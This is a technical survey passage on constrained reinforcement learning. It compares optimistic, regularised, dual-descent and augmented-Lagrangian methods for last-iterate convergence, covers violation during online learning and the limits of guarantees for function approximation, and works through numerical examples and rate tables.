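Averaging over runs hides their oscillations when they are out of phase. Suppose eight runs of the two-action example start 0.1 from the optimum, evenly spaced on a circle around it. Their average p is exactly 0.4 in every round, although the individual values range from about 0.3 to 0.5 at first and spread further with time. A learning curve averaged over seeds would suggest that every run had converged, so it is weak evidence about the final policy of any single run.

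The same pattern appeared in a version of Catch, a game in which a paddle must catch a falling ball. The constraint limited the paddle's time on the left side. The ordinary agent either caught the balls on the left but stayed there too long, or ignored them. The ReLOAD agent waited on the right until the last moment.

### Benchmark results

Moskovitz and colleagues tested ReLOAD on larger problems, for which they chose five simulated robot tasks where standard methods oscillate. They added it to IMPALA, a distributed actor-critic algorithm, on two of the tasks, and to DMPO, which improves the policy in small steps, on the other three. They ran eight seeds per method.

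Their main measure is the weighted reward, which subtracts from the task reward an estimate of the optimal multiplier times the overshoot, the amount by which cost exceeds the limit. The table gives the weighted reward at the end of training, with the mean overshoot in brackets:

| Task and limited quantity | Ordinary multiplier | PID control | ReLOAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, height | 355 (6) | 408 (49) | 549 (39) |
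| Reacher, velocity | 437 (117) | 429 (98) | 938 (210) |
| Walker, velocity | 196 (151) | 300 (150) | 321 (153) |
| Quadruped, torque | −255 (558) | −232 (603) | −137 (615) |
| Humanoid, height | 93 (577) | 40 (484) | 114 (521) |

ReLOAD had the highest weighted reward on all five tasks. Its lead over the next-best method was clear on the first two and within two standard errors on the other three. The PID baseline used K_P = 0.95 and K_D = 0.9 throughout, so the comparison does not show how well a controller tuned for each task could perform.

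However, ReLOAD overshot the limit by more than the ordinary method on four of the five tasks, though the difference on the Walker velocity task is within the margin of error. On Reacher, its overshoot was almost twice the ordinary method's. It still scored far higher, because the weighted score subtracts only about 0.11 of reward per unit of overshoot on that task. A policy that had converged to the constrained optimum would have no overshoot. The experiments therefore support the claim that ReLOAD finds better trade-offs and oscillates less, but not that its last policy is safe.

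They also tested a multiplier fixed at the average of the values learned by the ordinary method. On the Walker velocity task, it gave an overshoot of 502, more than three times that of any other method. On Humanoid, it earned no task reward. The scalarisation fallacy would predict both failures, even with the multiplier fixed near its optimum.

On a second benchmark, the Real-World RL Suite, most cost limits are so strict or so loose that little oscillation occurs. Moskovitz and colleagues conclude that ReLOAD solves nearly all of these problems at least as well as the baselines, but their detailed results for the Walker task are weaker. ReLOAD had the best weighted reward in 2 of 12 settings, both among the hardest. In the six easiest, its mean overshoot was between 15 and 36, while a baseline with a fixed penalty had none. The baselines use a different learning algorithm, so optimism may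 not have caused these differences.

### OPG-PD: a theorem for the policy itself

OPG-PD, the optimistic policy gradient primal-dual method that Ding and colleagues introduced in 2023, has a convergence proof for updates made directly to a policy table. The method keeps two copies of the policy and the multiplier, an anchor and a prediction. Each round has three steps:

1. Starting from the anchor, take a step along the previous round's gradient. This gives the prediction.
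2. Compute the gradient at the prediction.
3. Go back to the anchor and take a step along this new gradient. This gives the next anchor.

The first step predicts where the players are about to be. The second step makes the actual update using the gradient at that predicted point, and only this step needs a new evaluation of the policy.

If the limits on the variables are ignored, the scheme is the optimistic update in another form. The prediction in round t is the anchor plus ηgₜ₋₁, where gₜ₋₁ is the gradient at the previous prediction. The next prediction is the same anchor plus 2ηgₜ. The change between them is η(2gₜ − gₜ₋₁), which is the optimistic step. The two forms can differ once probabilities reach 0 or 1, or the multiplier reaches a bound.

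The theorem bounds the squared distance between the anchors and the set of optimal policies and multipliers by (1/(1 + C))ᵗ after t rounds, for some constant C > 0, so the distance shrinks geometrically. The number of rounds needed for accuracy ε grows as log²(1/ε), so going from an error of 0.01 to 0.0001 takes about four times as many rounds. For their regularised method, the corresponding bound grows as 1/ε⁶, up to logarithmic factors.

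This guarantee applies to the last policy. If training uses a slightly stricter limit, that policy also fully satisfies the original limit, and the designer can make the resulting loss of reward as small as desired.

The theorem has four conditions:

- Some policy meets the constraint with slack.
- The algorithm knows the exact values of each policy.
- Every state has a positive probability of being the starting state. A robot that always starts in the same position fails this condition.
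- All optimal policies spend the same share of time in each state. A task with two equally good routes to the goal can fail this condition, because an agent may split its time between them in any proportion.

### Why results for Markov games do not carry over

Researchers had already proved last-iterate convergence for two-player zero-sum Markov games, in which two agents act in a shared environment and one's gain is the other's loss. A constrained MDP is also a zero-sum game, between the policy and the multiplier, but those proofs do not apply to it.

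Each state in a Markov game can be treated as a small game whose payoffs include the value of the states that follow. Both players choose an action in every state, and some pair of strategies is optimal from every state. An algorithm can therefore solve the small games in parallel.

The multiplier is a single number for the whole problem, and it changes the payoff but not which state comes next. The best constrained policy can also depend on where episodes start, as in the earlier two-state example. In that case, no policy is optimal from every state, and solving state by state would find the wrong policy. Ding and colleagues instead measure the distance to the optimum across all states together, weighted by how often an optimal policy visits each one.

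In a problem with one state, such as the two-action example, these difficulties disappear and existing results for bilinear games apply.

### How fast is the geometric rate?

The constant C can be extremely small. It depends on the discount factor, the slack, the number of states and actions, the smallest starting probability and a further constant c that varies with the problem. With 10 states, 2 actions, γ = 0.9, a uniform starting distribution, a slack of 1 and the other constants at their worst-case values, C is about 5 × 10⁻²³ even if c = 1. The bound then takes more than 10²² rounds to halve.

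Lu and colleagues object that the rate depends on constants that may be unbounded. In the two-action example, the speed of convergence depends on the difference in cost between the actions, which determines how strongly the policy and the multiplier affect each other. If A costs 0.405, B costs 0.395 and the limit is 0.399, the optimal policy is still p = 0.4, but the difference in cost is 0.01 instead of 1. With η = 0.1, reducing the distance tenfold now takes about 4.6 million rounds instead of 454. The number of rounds grows without bound as the costs get closer, even though ε and the size of the problem stay the same.

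In experiments, OPG-PD converged much faster than the bound. Ding and colleagues ran it on a small random problem with step sizes of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. In all three cases the distance to the optimal policy shrank geometrically without oscillating, and larger steps were faster. At γ = 0.9, however, the theorem covers step sizes of at most 0.000125, and 0.1 is at least 800 times that limit. The theorem therefore does not explain the speed of these runs, which are evidence about the method on only one problem.

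In 2026, Lu and colleagues tested policy-based ReLOAD on a tabular problem, alongside several regularised and augmented-Lagrangian methods. They tuned every method by grid search and, for each, kept the best setting among those whose final policy broke the constraint by at most 0.001. Their own regularised method, which started from a policy already trained for 50 iterations, converged fastest. They did not test OPG-PD.

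## What do regularised and augmented-Lagrangian methods add?

Regularised and augmented-Lagrangian methods add curvature that the Lagrangian lacks, so the policy and the multiplier converge instead of oscillating. For finite problems with exactly known values, theorems bound the number of updates needed to reach a single final policy that is nearly optimal and nearly within the constraint limit. Regularisation changes the solution slightly, typically to a policy just over the limit, which training against a stricter limit corrects. The augmented Lagrangian doesn't change the solution, but its theorem requires many policy updates for every multiplier update.

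### How two extra terms create a single target

In the paper that introduced OPG-PD, Ding and colleagues also study a regularised Lagrangian:

L_τ(π, λ) = R(π) − λ (C(π) − b) + τ H(π) + (τ/2) λ²

H(π) is the entropy of the policy, the expected discounted sum of −log π(a | s) along an episode. It is zero for a deterministic policy and largest for one that picks all actions equally often. The policy maximises L_τ, so the entropy term is a bonus for randomising. The multiplier λ minimises L_τ, so the quadratic term penalises large values of λ. The weight τ sets the strength of both terms.

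The plain Lagrangian is linear in the occupancy measure, so many policies can tie for its maximum at λ⋆. The entropy bonus removes these ties by making the Lagrangian strictly concave in the occupancy measure, and the quadratic term makes it strictly convex in λ. Ding and colleagues prove that the regularised Lagrangian has exactly one saddle point.

In the two-action example, the regularised Lagrangian is minimised over the multiplier when p − 0.4 = τλ and maximised over the policy when λ = 1 + τ log((1 − p)/p). With τ = 0.08, the solution is λ = 1.006 and p = 0.4805, so the policy exceeds the limit by τλ = 0.0805. The violation equals τλ in any constrained MDP where the regularised multiplier lies strictly between zero and its cap. The quadratic term has gradient τλ in the multiplier, and at the solution the constraint violation must balance it.

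The two terms also supply friction. In each round, the update multiplies the old multiplier and the old logit by 1 − ητ before adding the gradient step, which pulls the point inwards. The delay between the policy and the multiplier still pushes it outwards, by a fraction of about η²/8 per round in this example. The pull wins only if η is below roughly 8τ, so a smaller τ also needs a smaller step. The table sets η equal to τ:

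| τ and η | p at the saddle point | Excess over the limit | Rounds to shrink the distance tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.4805 | 0.0805 | 410 |
| 0.04 | 0.4404 | 0.0404 | 1,640 |
| 0.01 | 0.4100 | 0.0100 | 26,200 |

Halving the excess takes four times as many rounds.

### RPG-PD

The regularised policy gradient primal-dual method, RPG-PD, applies these updates to a policy table in a constrained MDP. Let Qₜ(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following πₜ, when the reward is r − λₜc − τ log πₜ. Each round computes

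πₜ₊₁(a | s) ∝ πₜ(a | s) · exp(η Qₜ(s, a))

λₜ₊₁ = (1 − ητ) λₜ + η (C(πₜ) − b), moved to the nearest point of [0, U]

Because the term −log πₜ grows without limit as an action's probability approaches zero, Ding and colleagues also keep every probability above a small minimum.

Their Theorem 2 measures the distance Φ to the regularised saddle point, which combines the KL divergence between the policies with the squared error of the multiplier. After t rounds,

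Φ ≤ e^(−ητt) Φ₁ + (η/τ) K²

where Φ₁ is the starting distance and K is a constant that depends on the discount factor, the slack and the minimum probability. The first term vanishes geometrically. The second is a floor that only a smaller step size lowers. For γ = 0.9, K is at least 20, so with τ = 0.08 a floor of 0.01 requires a step size of at most 2 × 10⁻⁶. The first term then needs about 6 million rounds to shrink by a factor of e.

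Ding and colleagues set τ in proportion to ε² and η in proportion to ε⁴ to get within ε of the best return and of the limit. Since the distance shrinks by a fraction ητ per round, the method needs about 1/ε⁶ rounds, up to logarithmic factors. This count depends only logarithmically on the number of actions and not at all on the number of states. The method assumes only Slater's condition and exact values. Unlike OPG-PD, it does not need every state to be a possible starting state.

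On the random test problem where OPG-PD reached the optimal return, RPG-PD with τ = 0.08 damped its early oscillation, settled at a slightly lower return and met the constraint at the end. A positive multiplier λ at the regularised saddle point implies a constraint violation of τλ, so λ was probably close to zero. The step size of 0.1 was at least twice the largest that Theorem 2 allows.

The proof covers a single constraint. Müller and colleagues extended the method to several constraints, for episodes with a fixed number of steps H. They also removed the minimum probability, which had required solving a small convex problem in every round. Their bound on the violation of each constraint is

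H^(3/2) √(2Φ) + τU + (H²/Ξ + τH log|A|)/U

where Ξ is the smallest slack of a policy that meets all the constraints. The last term shrinks only if the cap U is large, and a large cap makes τU large unless τ is tiny. With H = 5 and Ξ = 1, bringing each of these two terms down to about 0.01 takes a cap of 2,500 and a τ of 4 × 10⁻⁶. This is one reason their rate is as slow as 1/ε¹⁰.

### Training against a stricter limit

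If the regularised solution exceeds the limit by τλ, training can use a lower limit to compensate. In the two-action example with τ = 0.08, a training limit of 0.3174 puts the saddle point at p = 0.4. The limit has to drop by 0.0826, slightly more than the original excess of 0.0805, because the stricter limit raises λ to 1.032.

A designer does not know λ in advance, so has to use an upper bound. If the bound is 2, the correction is 0.16 and the training limit is 0.24. The saddle point is then at p = 0.325, which is safe but earns 19% less than the optimum.

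Tightening the limit by δ lowers the best return by at most (δ/ξ)(P⋆ − R(π̄)), where π̄ is a policy with slack ξ ≥ δ. This holds because a mixture that follows π⋆ with probability 1 − δ/ξ and π̄ otherwise meets the tighter limit. With δ = 0.08, ξ = 0.4 and P⋆ − R(π̄) = 0.4, the return falls by at most 0.08. If δ is larger than the greatest slack of any policy, no policy can meet the tighter limit.

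Ding and colleagues prove that, as with OPG-PD, a suitable margin δ brings the last policy fully within the original limit at a loss of at most ε, if ε is small enough. This result requires exact values. If costs are estimated, δ also has to cover the estimation error.

### Dual descent

Dual descent returns to the older approach of solving the policy problem almost completely for each multiplier. Without regularisation this fails, as the two-action example showed, because the best policy jumps from always A to always B when λ passes 1. An entropy bonus replaces the jump with a smooth curve:

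p(λ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(1 − λ)/τ))

With τ = 0.08, the policy moves from p = 0.78 at λ = 0.9 to p = 0.22 at λ = 1.1. The new dual function is minimised at λ = 1.032, where p = 0.4, so entropy alone causes no violation. It can reduce the return somewhat in larger problems, but *A Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Entropy Regularization* (Ying, Ding and Lavaei, 2021) bounds this loss by τ log|A|/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and four actions, guaranteeing a loss below 1% of the maximum return requires a τ of about 0.007.

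Their algorithm has two loops. The outer loop extrapolates the multiplier from its last two values, a form of momentum, and takes a clipped gradient step from there. For each new multiplier, the inner loop runs the natural policy gradient with the entropy bonus and measures the cost of the resulting policy. After the outer loop ends, one more inner run produces the policy for the final multiplier.

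The inner loop is fast because its error shrinks by a factor of about γ per update. A tenfold reduction takes about 22 updates for γ = 0.9 and 229 for γ = 0.99. The outer loop is fast because the smooth curve makes the dual function smooth. If the dual value is within ε of its minimum, the return and cost of the matching policy are within a multiple of √ε of their targets. This guarantee does not hold in general without entropy.

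Ying and colleagues prove that about 1/ε² policy updates are enough for the original problem when τ is proportional to ε. With one constraint, bisection on λ reduces the growth in total updates to log²(1/ε). If the best policy for the current λ exceeds the limit, λ⋆ is greater than λ, and otherwise it is at most λ, so each test halves the interval containing λ⋆. In the example, ten tests narrow the interval from [0, 2] to a width of 0.002, which determines p to within about 0.006.

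In *Algorithm for Constrained Markov Decision Process with Linear Convergence*, Gladin and colleagues (2022) also obtain a logarithmic rate when there are few constraints. Lu and colleagues point out that this rate applies only when ε is very small.

All these proofs assume coverage, meaning that every policy visits every state with some minimum probability. OPG-PD's condition on the starting states guarantees this. Ying and colleagues also assume strong duality for the regularised problem, which the later work proves.

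### One policy update per multiplier step

Lu and colleagues start from dual descent and remove two of its obstacles, the coverage assumption and the inner loop. Their multiplier update is

λₜ₊₁ = (1 − βμ) λₜ + β (C(πₜ) − b), moved to the nearest point of the allowed range

β is the step size and μ the weight of the quadratic term, which is now separate from the entropy weight τ. Between multiplier updates, the policy takes K natural-gradient steps from where it last stopped. After the last round, a final run of policy updates, whose number grows only as log(1/ε), trains a policy for the last multiplier. The guarantee covers this recovered policy and not the one that training held in the last round.

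A new bound on how quickly the dual function's slope can change removes the need for the coverage assumption. For one constraint, the new bound is 1/(τ(1 − γ)³). The earlier bound also divides by the smallest probability of visiting a state. With 100 equally likely starting states, four actions and γ = 0.9, the earlier bound can be about 5,600 times larger, and the step size it allows for the multiplier is smaller by the same factor.

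The policy step uses the largest allowed step size, which sets the new policy to

πₜ₊₁(a | s) ∝ exp(Qₜ(s, a)/τ)

In a problem with a single decision, this solves the inner problem exactly. The two-action example with τ = 0.08, β = 0.1, μ = 0 and λ₀ = 0 then no longer circles. The policy picks A almost every time for the first dozen rounds while the multiplier climbs, then falls to p = 0.48 in round 20 and 0.402 in round 30, never going below the limit. It doesn't overshoot because it responds fully to each multiplier without delay.

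When an episode has many steps, one update does not solve the inner problem, because Qₜ still describes the old policy's future behaviour. The tracking analysis bounds the resulting lag. The multiplier moves only a little per round, so the best policy for it also moves only a little. Each policy update then removes part of the distance to this moving target. If Φₜ now stands for that distance and dₜ is the latest movement of the multiplier, then for one constraint

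Φₜ₊₁ ≤ ½ (1 + γ) γ^(K−1) · (Φₜ + 2dₜ/(1 − γ)²)

With γ = 0.9 and one policy update per round, the distance settles at no more than 19 times the drift term 2dₜ/(1 − γ)². With ten updates per round, the bound falls to 0.6 times that term. A smaller β reduces dₜ, so updating the multiplier slowly can compensate for making only one policy update per round.

The rates follow from how slow the multiplier has to be. Each update removes a fraction of about βμ of its remaining error, so training takes about 1/(βμ) rounds, and both τ and μ are proportional to ε:

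- If the inner loop solves each problem accurately, β can be proportional to ε. This gives 1/ε², the same rate as Ying and colleagues but without momentum or coverage.
- With one policy update per round, the lag causes an error of about β/ε³ in the final policy. Keeping this below ε requires β to be proportional to ε⁴, which gives 1/ε⁵.
- If the first policy is already very close to its target, each update roughly squares the distance instead of shrinking it by a fixed factor. The final error is then about β²/ε⁴, so β can be proportional to ε^2.5, which gives 1/ε^3.5.

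The third result requires the starting policy to be close to its target. For γ = 0.99, the squared distance is multiplied by 99, so squaring helps only if every log-probability is within about 0.01 of its target. Lu and colleagues get this close by training the first policy for a number of updates that grows as log(1/ε). Using two updates per round improves the rate further to 1/ε^2.75, and using three improves it to 1/ε^2.375.

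Regularising the multiplier makes these rates possible, but it brings back an excess of order μλ. Without the quadratic term, the same approach has complexity 1/ε⁴ with an accurate inner loop and 1/ε⁷ with single updates, and it has to average the multipliers.

### The augmented Lagrangian

The augmented Lagrangian adds a penalty on the squared violation instead of regularising the policy and the multiplier. *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, an earlier 2026 paper by the same group as Lu and colleagues, applies it to constrained MDPs. With v = C(π) − b for the amount over the limit and β for the penalty weight, the objective is

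R(π) − (β/2) · max(0, v + λ/β)² + λ²/(2β)

Where the maximum is positive, this equals R(π) − λv − (β/2)v². The quadratic penalty is zero at v = 0, so unlike the entropy bonus it does not move the solution. If the cost is more than λ/β below the limit, the first bracket is zero and further slack does not increase the objective.

Each round first looks for a policy that nearly maximises this objective for the current λ, which is the inner problem. It then updates the multiplier:

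λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + (β/2) · max(v, −λₜ/β)

A constraint violation raises λ. A policy with plenty of slack lowers λ, but by at most half in one round, so λ does not need to be clipped at zero.

In the two-action example with β = 5, the best p for a given λ satisfies 5v + λ = 1. Starting from λ = 0:

| Round | λ | p | Excess over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
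| 4 | 0.875 | 0.425 | 0.025 |

The excess halves each round because the multiplier step is half of β. A step of the full β would reach λ = 1 and p = 0.4 in the second round. A larger penalty reduces the first violation, to 0.02 for β = 50, but makes the inner problem ill-conditioned and therefore harder to solve. Every policy in the table still exceeds the limit, but a stricter training limit fixes this here too. With a training limit of 0.375, the fourth policy has a cost of exactly 0.4.

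At λ = 1, all policies tie under the ordinary Lagrangian, but the augmented Lagrangian has a single best policy, p = 0.4. Its squared penalty breaks the tie that causes the scalarisation fallacy.

The inner problem is harder than ordinary reinforcement learning because the penalty depends on the policy's expected cost. The objective has the same gradient as a task with reward r − max(0, λ + βv) c, so the reward changes with the policy and the standard arguments for a fixed reward do not apply. The paper uses projected Q-ascent, which adds a multiple of the action values to the action probabilities and then replaces the result with the nearest valid distribution. The remaining error falls as 1/k after k steps.

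The theorem requires T = 1/ε² rounds, and the inner problem in round t needs an accuracy of about 1/t², which takes about t² steps. Over all rounds, this adds up to about T³ = 1/ε⁶ steps. The general bound is pessimistic for the two-action example, where the excess falls geometrically with the number of rounds.

This guarantee again requires every state to have a positive probability of being the starting state. The inner error bound grows with the inverse square of the smallest starting probability, so it is up to a million times larger with 1,000 equally likely states than with a single state. The paper lists this dependence as its main limitation in the tabular setting.

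### The guarantees side by side

The table lists results for problems with finitely many states and actions, where the algorithm knows every policy's exact return and cost. Rates are in terms of the number of policy updates and leave out logarithmic factors, except where the whole rate is logarithmic. The table includes the method of Alessandro Montenegro and co-authors (2024), which regularises only the multiplier, for comparison. ReLOAD and OPG-PD are the optimistic methods from the previous section.

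| Method | Constraints | Updates for accuracy ε | Extra work to halve ε | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPG-PD (Ding and colleagues) | One | 1/ε⁶ | 64 times | Minimum probability for every action |
| OPG-PD (Ding and colleagues) | One | log²(1/ε) | Small | Coverage; all optimal policies visit states equally often; constants may be unbounded |
| Dual descent (Ying and colleagues) | Several | 1/ε² | 4 times | Coverage; inner loop |
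| Dual bisection (Ying and colleagues) | One | log²(1/ε) | Small | Coverage; inner loop |
| Dual method (Gladin and colleagues) | Several, but few | log(1/ε) | Small | Coverage; inner loop; only for very small ε |
| Montenegro and co-authors | Several | 1/ε² | 4 times | Coverage; constants may be unbounded |
| ReLOAD | Several | No rate | Unknown | Updates on occupancy measures |
| Regularised primal-dual (Müller and colleagues) | Several | 1/ε¹⁰ | 1,024 times | Fixed episode length |
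| Augmented Lagrangian | Several | 1/ε⁶ | 64 times | Coverage; inner loop |
| Regularised dual descent (Lu and colleagues) | Several | 1/ε² | 4 times | Inner loop |
| The same with one policy update per round | Several | 1/ε⁵ | 32 times | None beyond Slater's condition |
| The same with a close start | Several | 1/ε^3.5 | 11 times | First policy close to its target |

Lu and colleagues list coverage as a condition of RPG-PD as well, but Ding and colleagues state their theorem without it.

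A method with a faster rate in the table is not necessarily faster, because the hidden constants differ. On Constrained Cliff World, the grid task from the section on convergence theorems, RPG-PD, dual descent and the augmented Lagrangian all converged without noticeable oscillation, although their rates range from 1/ε² to 1/ε⁶. ReLOAD oscillated rapidly at first and then converged. The method of Müller and colleagues did not reach the optimal policy. As in the later test by Lu and colleagues, the experimenters tuned every method by grid search, so the comparison shows how each method performs with good settings but gives little evidence of how hard those settings are to find.

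### Violation during learning

A guarantee for the last policy does not limit harm during training. For an agent that learns in the real environment, the relevant measure is the positive-part total, also called strong violation. Müller and colleagues proved that a multiplier-based algorithm can keep this total growing more slowly than the number of episodes, answering a question that Efroni and colleagues had left open.

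The algorithm runs the regularised updates on an estimated model of the environment. To encourage exploration, it adds a bonus to the estimated rewards, utilities and entropy of actions it has rarely tried. With high probability, the strong violation and the strong regret after K episodes are each at most a constant times K^0.93. Strong regret adds up the lost return over only the episodes where that loss is positive. The theorem assumes Slater's condition, finitely many states and actions, and a fixed episode length.

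The bound is weak in practice because the average violation per episode falls only as K^(−0.07), so halving it takes more than 16,000 times as many episodes. The number of episodes that exceed the limit by at least ε is at most about K^0.93/ε. Even with a constant of 1, this bound stays above 10% of episodes for ε = 0.1 until K passes 10²⁸. Müller and colleagues consider their theoretical parameter choices overly pessimistic and chose the settings for their experiments by hand.

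No algorithm can avoid violations in every episode without further assumptions, because the agent cannot know that an action is unsafe before trying it. But if the algorithm uses a stricter limit, with a margin that shrinks at a suitable rate as K grows, the share of episodes that violate the original limit at all goes to zero.

*Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) proposes FlexDOME. In episode t, the algorithm trains against a limit tightened by a margin proportional to t^(−1/6), up to a logarithmic factor. The margin is large early on, when the agent knows little about the environment, and shrinks as data accumulate. The regularisation weight also falls as t^(−1/6), and the step size falls as t^(−5/6).

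Their proof bounds each episode's violation by

max(0, H^(3/2) √(2Φₜ) + (4H/Ξ) τₜ − margin)

The first term is the distance from the current regularised solution, and the second is the bias from regularisation. Earlier work used the sum of all margins to offset the sum of all errors, which does not work when violations cannot cancel across episodes. Zuo and colleagues instead choose a margin that falls no faster than any of the errors, so after some point it covers them in every episode and violations stop accumulating. The strong violation therefore stays constant over T episodes, up to logarithmic factors, and the strong regret grows as T^(5/6).

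The constant can be very large, because the proof counts the maximum possible violation, H, for every episode until the margin is small enough. The margin must include at least (4H/Ξ) t^(−1/6) to cover the regularisation bias. In the two-action example, with H = 1 and Ξ = 0.4, this part alone is 10 t^(−1/6). It stays above 0.4, the largest slack any policy has, for the first 244 million episodes, so no policy can meet the tightened limit until then. The bias in the example is only about τₜ, a tenth of what the margin allows for, because the true multiplier is close to 1 while the cap is 10.

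Zuo and colleagues also prove that, with a fixed step size, weight and margin, the policy after about 1/ε⁴ episodes meets the limit exactly and has a return within a multiple of ε of the optimum. This rate applies to an agent with exact values. Under the decaying schedule, their bound on the error from estimating the environment falls only as t^(−1/6), which corresponds to 1/ε⁶ episodes.

The FlexDOME experiments used random problems with 20 states, 5 actions and 5 steps per episode, and a margin 10⁻⁵ times the theoretical value, which is too conservative. FlexDOME kept the violation close to zero in each episode, even when it had to estimate the limit from noisy observations, while the ordinary primal-dual method and an earlier regularised algorithm oscillated and accumulated violations. With a fixed limit, FlexDOME earned slightly less reward than the earlier regularised algorithm. Without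 regularisation, it oscillated severely despite the margin. These results, averaged over five seeds, support combining the margin with regularisation, but they do not test the margin for which the theorem holds.

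## Does any guarantee cover the deep network that is deployed?

No theorem covers a deployed deep network under conditions that anyone has checked. Last-iterate proofs extend beyond the tabular setting, but they assume that the policy class can follow the ideal update almost exactly. Apparently no one has published a measurement of how closely a deep network does so. An operator can still bound the expected cost of one frozen network by testing it on enough fresh episodes, though the bound holds only under the test conditions.

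### From tables to features

A policy table has one logit for each state-action pair. A log-linear policy computes the logits from a smaller set of weights:

π(a | s) ∝ exp(θ · φ(s, a))

A log-linear policy describes each state-action pair by a fixed list of d features, φ(s, a), and training adjusts only the d weights in θ. A table is the special case with a separate feature for every pair. The last layer of a neural network that outputs logits also has this form, with the activations of the final hidden layer as features. Training normally changes those activations too, so theorems about log-linear policies cover such a network only if its earlier layers stay frozen.

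With a tabular policy, the natural policy gradient adds a multiple of the action value Q(s, a) to each logit. With features φ(s, a), it fits weights w so that φ(s, a) · w is close to Q(s, a), then adds a multiple of w to the policy parameters θ. The approximation error ε_bias is the fitting error that remains with the best w.

The corridor shows how large this error can be. In the version where going forward from room 1 costs 1, suppose the multiplier is 0.9 and the policy goes forward with probability 0.4 in both rooms. Going forward is then worth 1 in room 2 but 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.9 = −0.54 in room 1, and leaving is worth 0. If the features are the same in both rooms, the fit must give "forward" the same value in both. The best choice is 0.23, which is off by 0.77 in each room.

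### Where the fit has to be good

For policies that are not log-linear, the natural policy gradient solves a similar regression. Apart from a constant factor, its direction is the w that minimises

E[ (w · ∇log π_θ(a | s) − A(s, a))² ]

where A is the advantage. The inputs to the regression are the gradients of the policy's own log-probabilities, and the literature calls this compatible function approximation. In the two-action example with a single logit, the gradients are 1 − p for A and −p for B, and w = 1 − λ fits the advantages exactly.

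The expectation is over the states that the current policy visits, but the convergence proof requires a good fit on the states that the optimal policy visits. The transfer error is the squared error, on the optimal policy's states, of the w fitted to the current policy's data. If the current policy always leaves the corridor from room 1, its data contain nothing about room 2, and the fitted w can be wrong there by any amount. Ding and colleagues also require a finite relative condition number, which limits how much a sampling error in w can grow when the states change.

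Transfer error is an average, as *On the Model-Misspecification in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out, so it can be small even when errors in rarely visited states are large. Lu and colleagues instead fit the action values on a small, fixed set of state-action pairs, which they choose from the features alone. With d features, they need at most d(d + 1)/2 pairs, or 1,830 for 60 features. The error at any other pair is then at most (1 + √d) times ε_bias, plus a term for incomplete fitting. The policy no longer needs to visit the right states, but ε_bias now has to bound the error at every pair. The method also needs value estimates at the chosen pairs, which are easy to get in a simulator that can start from any state and hard to get on a physical robot.

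### The Fisher matrix and gradient domination

Some theorems allow any differentiable policy, including a neural network, but they add conditions on its gradients. The Fisher matrix is

F(θ) = E[ ∇log π_θ(a | s) ∇log π_θ(a | s)ᵀ ]

The Fisher information matrix measures how strongly a small change in each direction of the parameters alters the action probabilities. The matrix is non-degenerate if every direction has at least a fixed minimum effect, whatever the current parameters.

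Common policies fail this condition. With a single logit, F equals p(1 − p), which is 0.24 at p = 0.4 but only 0.000045 at a logit of 10. It approaches zero as the logit grows, so it has no positive lower bound. Lu and colleagues cite a proof that the condition fails for log-linear policies in general. It also fails for networks with ReLU units, which compute v · max(0, wx). Doubling w and halving v leaves the output unchanged, so at least one direction in the parameters has no effect on the output.

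Montenegro, Papini and colleagues (2024), in *Last-Iterate Global Convergence of Policy Gradients for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, state their requirements differently. Their algorithm, C-PG, handles continuous states and actions. They assume that the Lagrangian has a saddle point within the policy class and that it satisfies weak gradient domination:

‖∇L‖^ψ ≥ α · (best value − current value) − β

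for some ψ between 1 and 2 and some α > 0. When β is 0, the slope can vanish only at a policy that is already the best for the current multiplier, so training cannot stall elsewhere.

*Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025), which uses the same algorithm and assumptions, lists softmax tables among the policies that satisfy this with ψ = 1 and β = 0. But in the two-action example, no single α works for every logit. For λ below 1, the slope in the logit is (1 − λ)p(1 − p) and the shortfall is (1 − λ)(1 − p), so the slope divided by the shortfall is p, which is only 0.01 when the policy picks A 1% of the time. For general policies, Lu and colleagues also list coverage and a non-degenerate Fisher matrix among the requirements of C-PG.

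The saddle-point assumption fails in the corridor when the network cannot tell the rooms apart, because a saddle point would imply a zero duality gap within the policy class, and the gap there is positive. The theorem of Ding and colleagues does not need a zero gap, but the gap enters its error bound through ε_bias.

One version of C-PG learns a probability distribution from which it draws network parameters, so its last iterate is a distribution rather than a single network. An operator who draws one network and keeps it has the same problem as with a mixture policy.

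### The accuracy conditions in numbers

Mondal and Aggarwal (2024), in *Last-Iterate Convergence of General Parameterized Policies in Constrained MDPs*, prove that the final policy's reward shortfall and constraint violation are of order ε + ε_bias^(1/6). Leaving out constants, an ε_bias of 0.01 gives an error floor of 0.46, and a floor of 0.1 requires an ε_bias of 10⁻⁶. More training data do not lower the floor.

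The other papers require ε_bias to be below a power of the target error ε. The table gives this requirement for ε = 0.1, up to constants. PDR-ANPG is Mondal and Aggarwal's method, and the remaining methods come from the previous section.

| Method | Policies | Updates for accuracy ε | What ε_bias measures | ε_bias for ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPG-PD | Log-linear | 1/ε⁶ | Mean squared error in action values | 10⁻⁸ |
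| PDR-ANPG | General, non-degenerate Fisher matrix | 1/ε⁴ | Half the mean squared error in advantages | 10⁻⁶ |
| C-PG | General, gradient domination | 1/ε⁶ | Misfit, with a limit that depends on the Fisher matrix | No fixed power |
| Augmented Lagrangian | Log-linear | 1/ε⁶ | KL divergence from the ideal updated policy | 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Regularised dual descent with a close start | Log-linear | 1/ε^3.5 | Largest error in any action value | 10⁻⁴ |

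These numbers are not directly comparable, because each paper defines ε_bias in its own way. A mean squared error of 10⁻⁸ means a typical error of 10⁻⁴, the same size as the limit for regularised dual descent, which is stricter in that it applies to every state-action pair. For PDR-ANPG the typical error is about 10⁻³. With a KL divergence of 10⁻¹⁶, the action probabilities in a typical state can differ by only about 10⁻⁸. *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* gives this last condition as 1/ε¹⁶, which would be no restriction, but its proof requires ε¹⁶.

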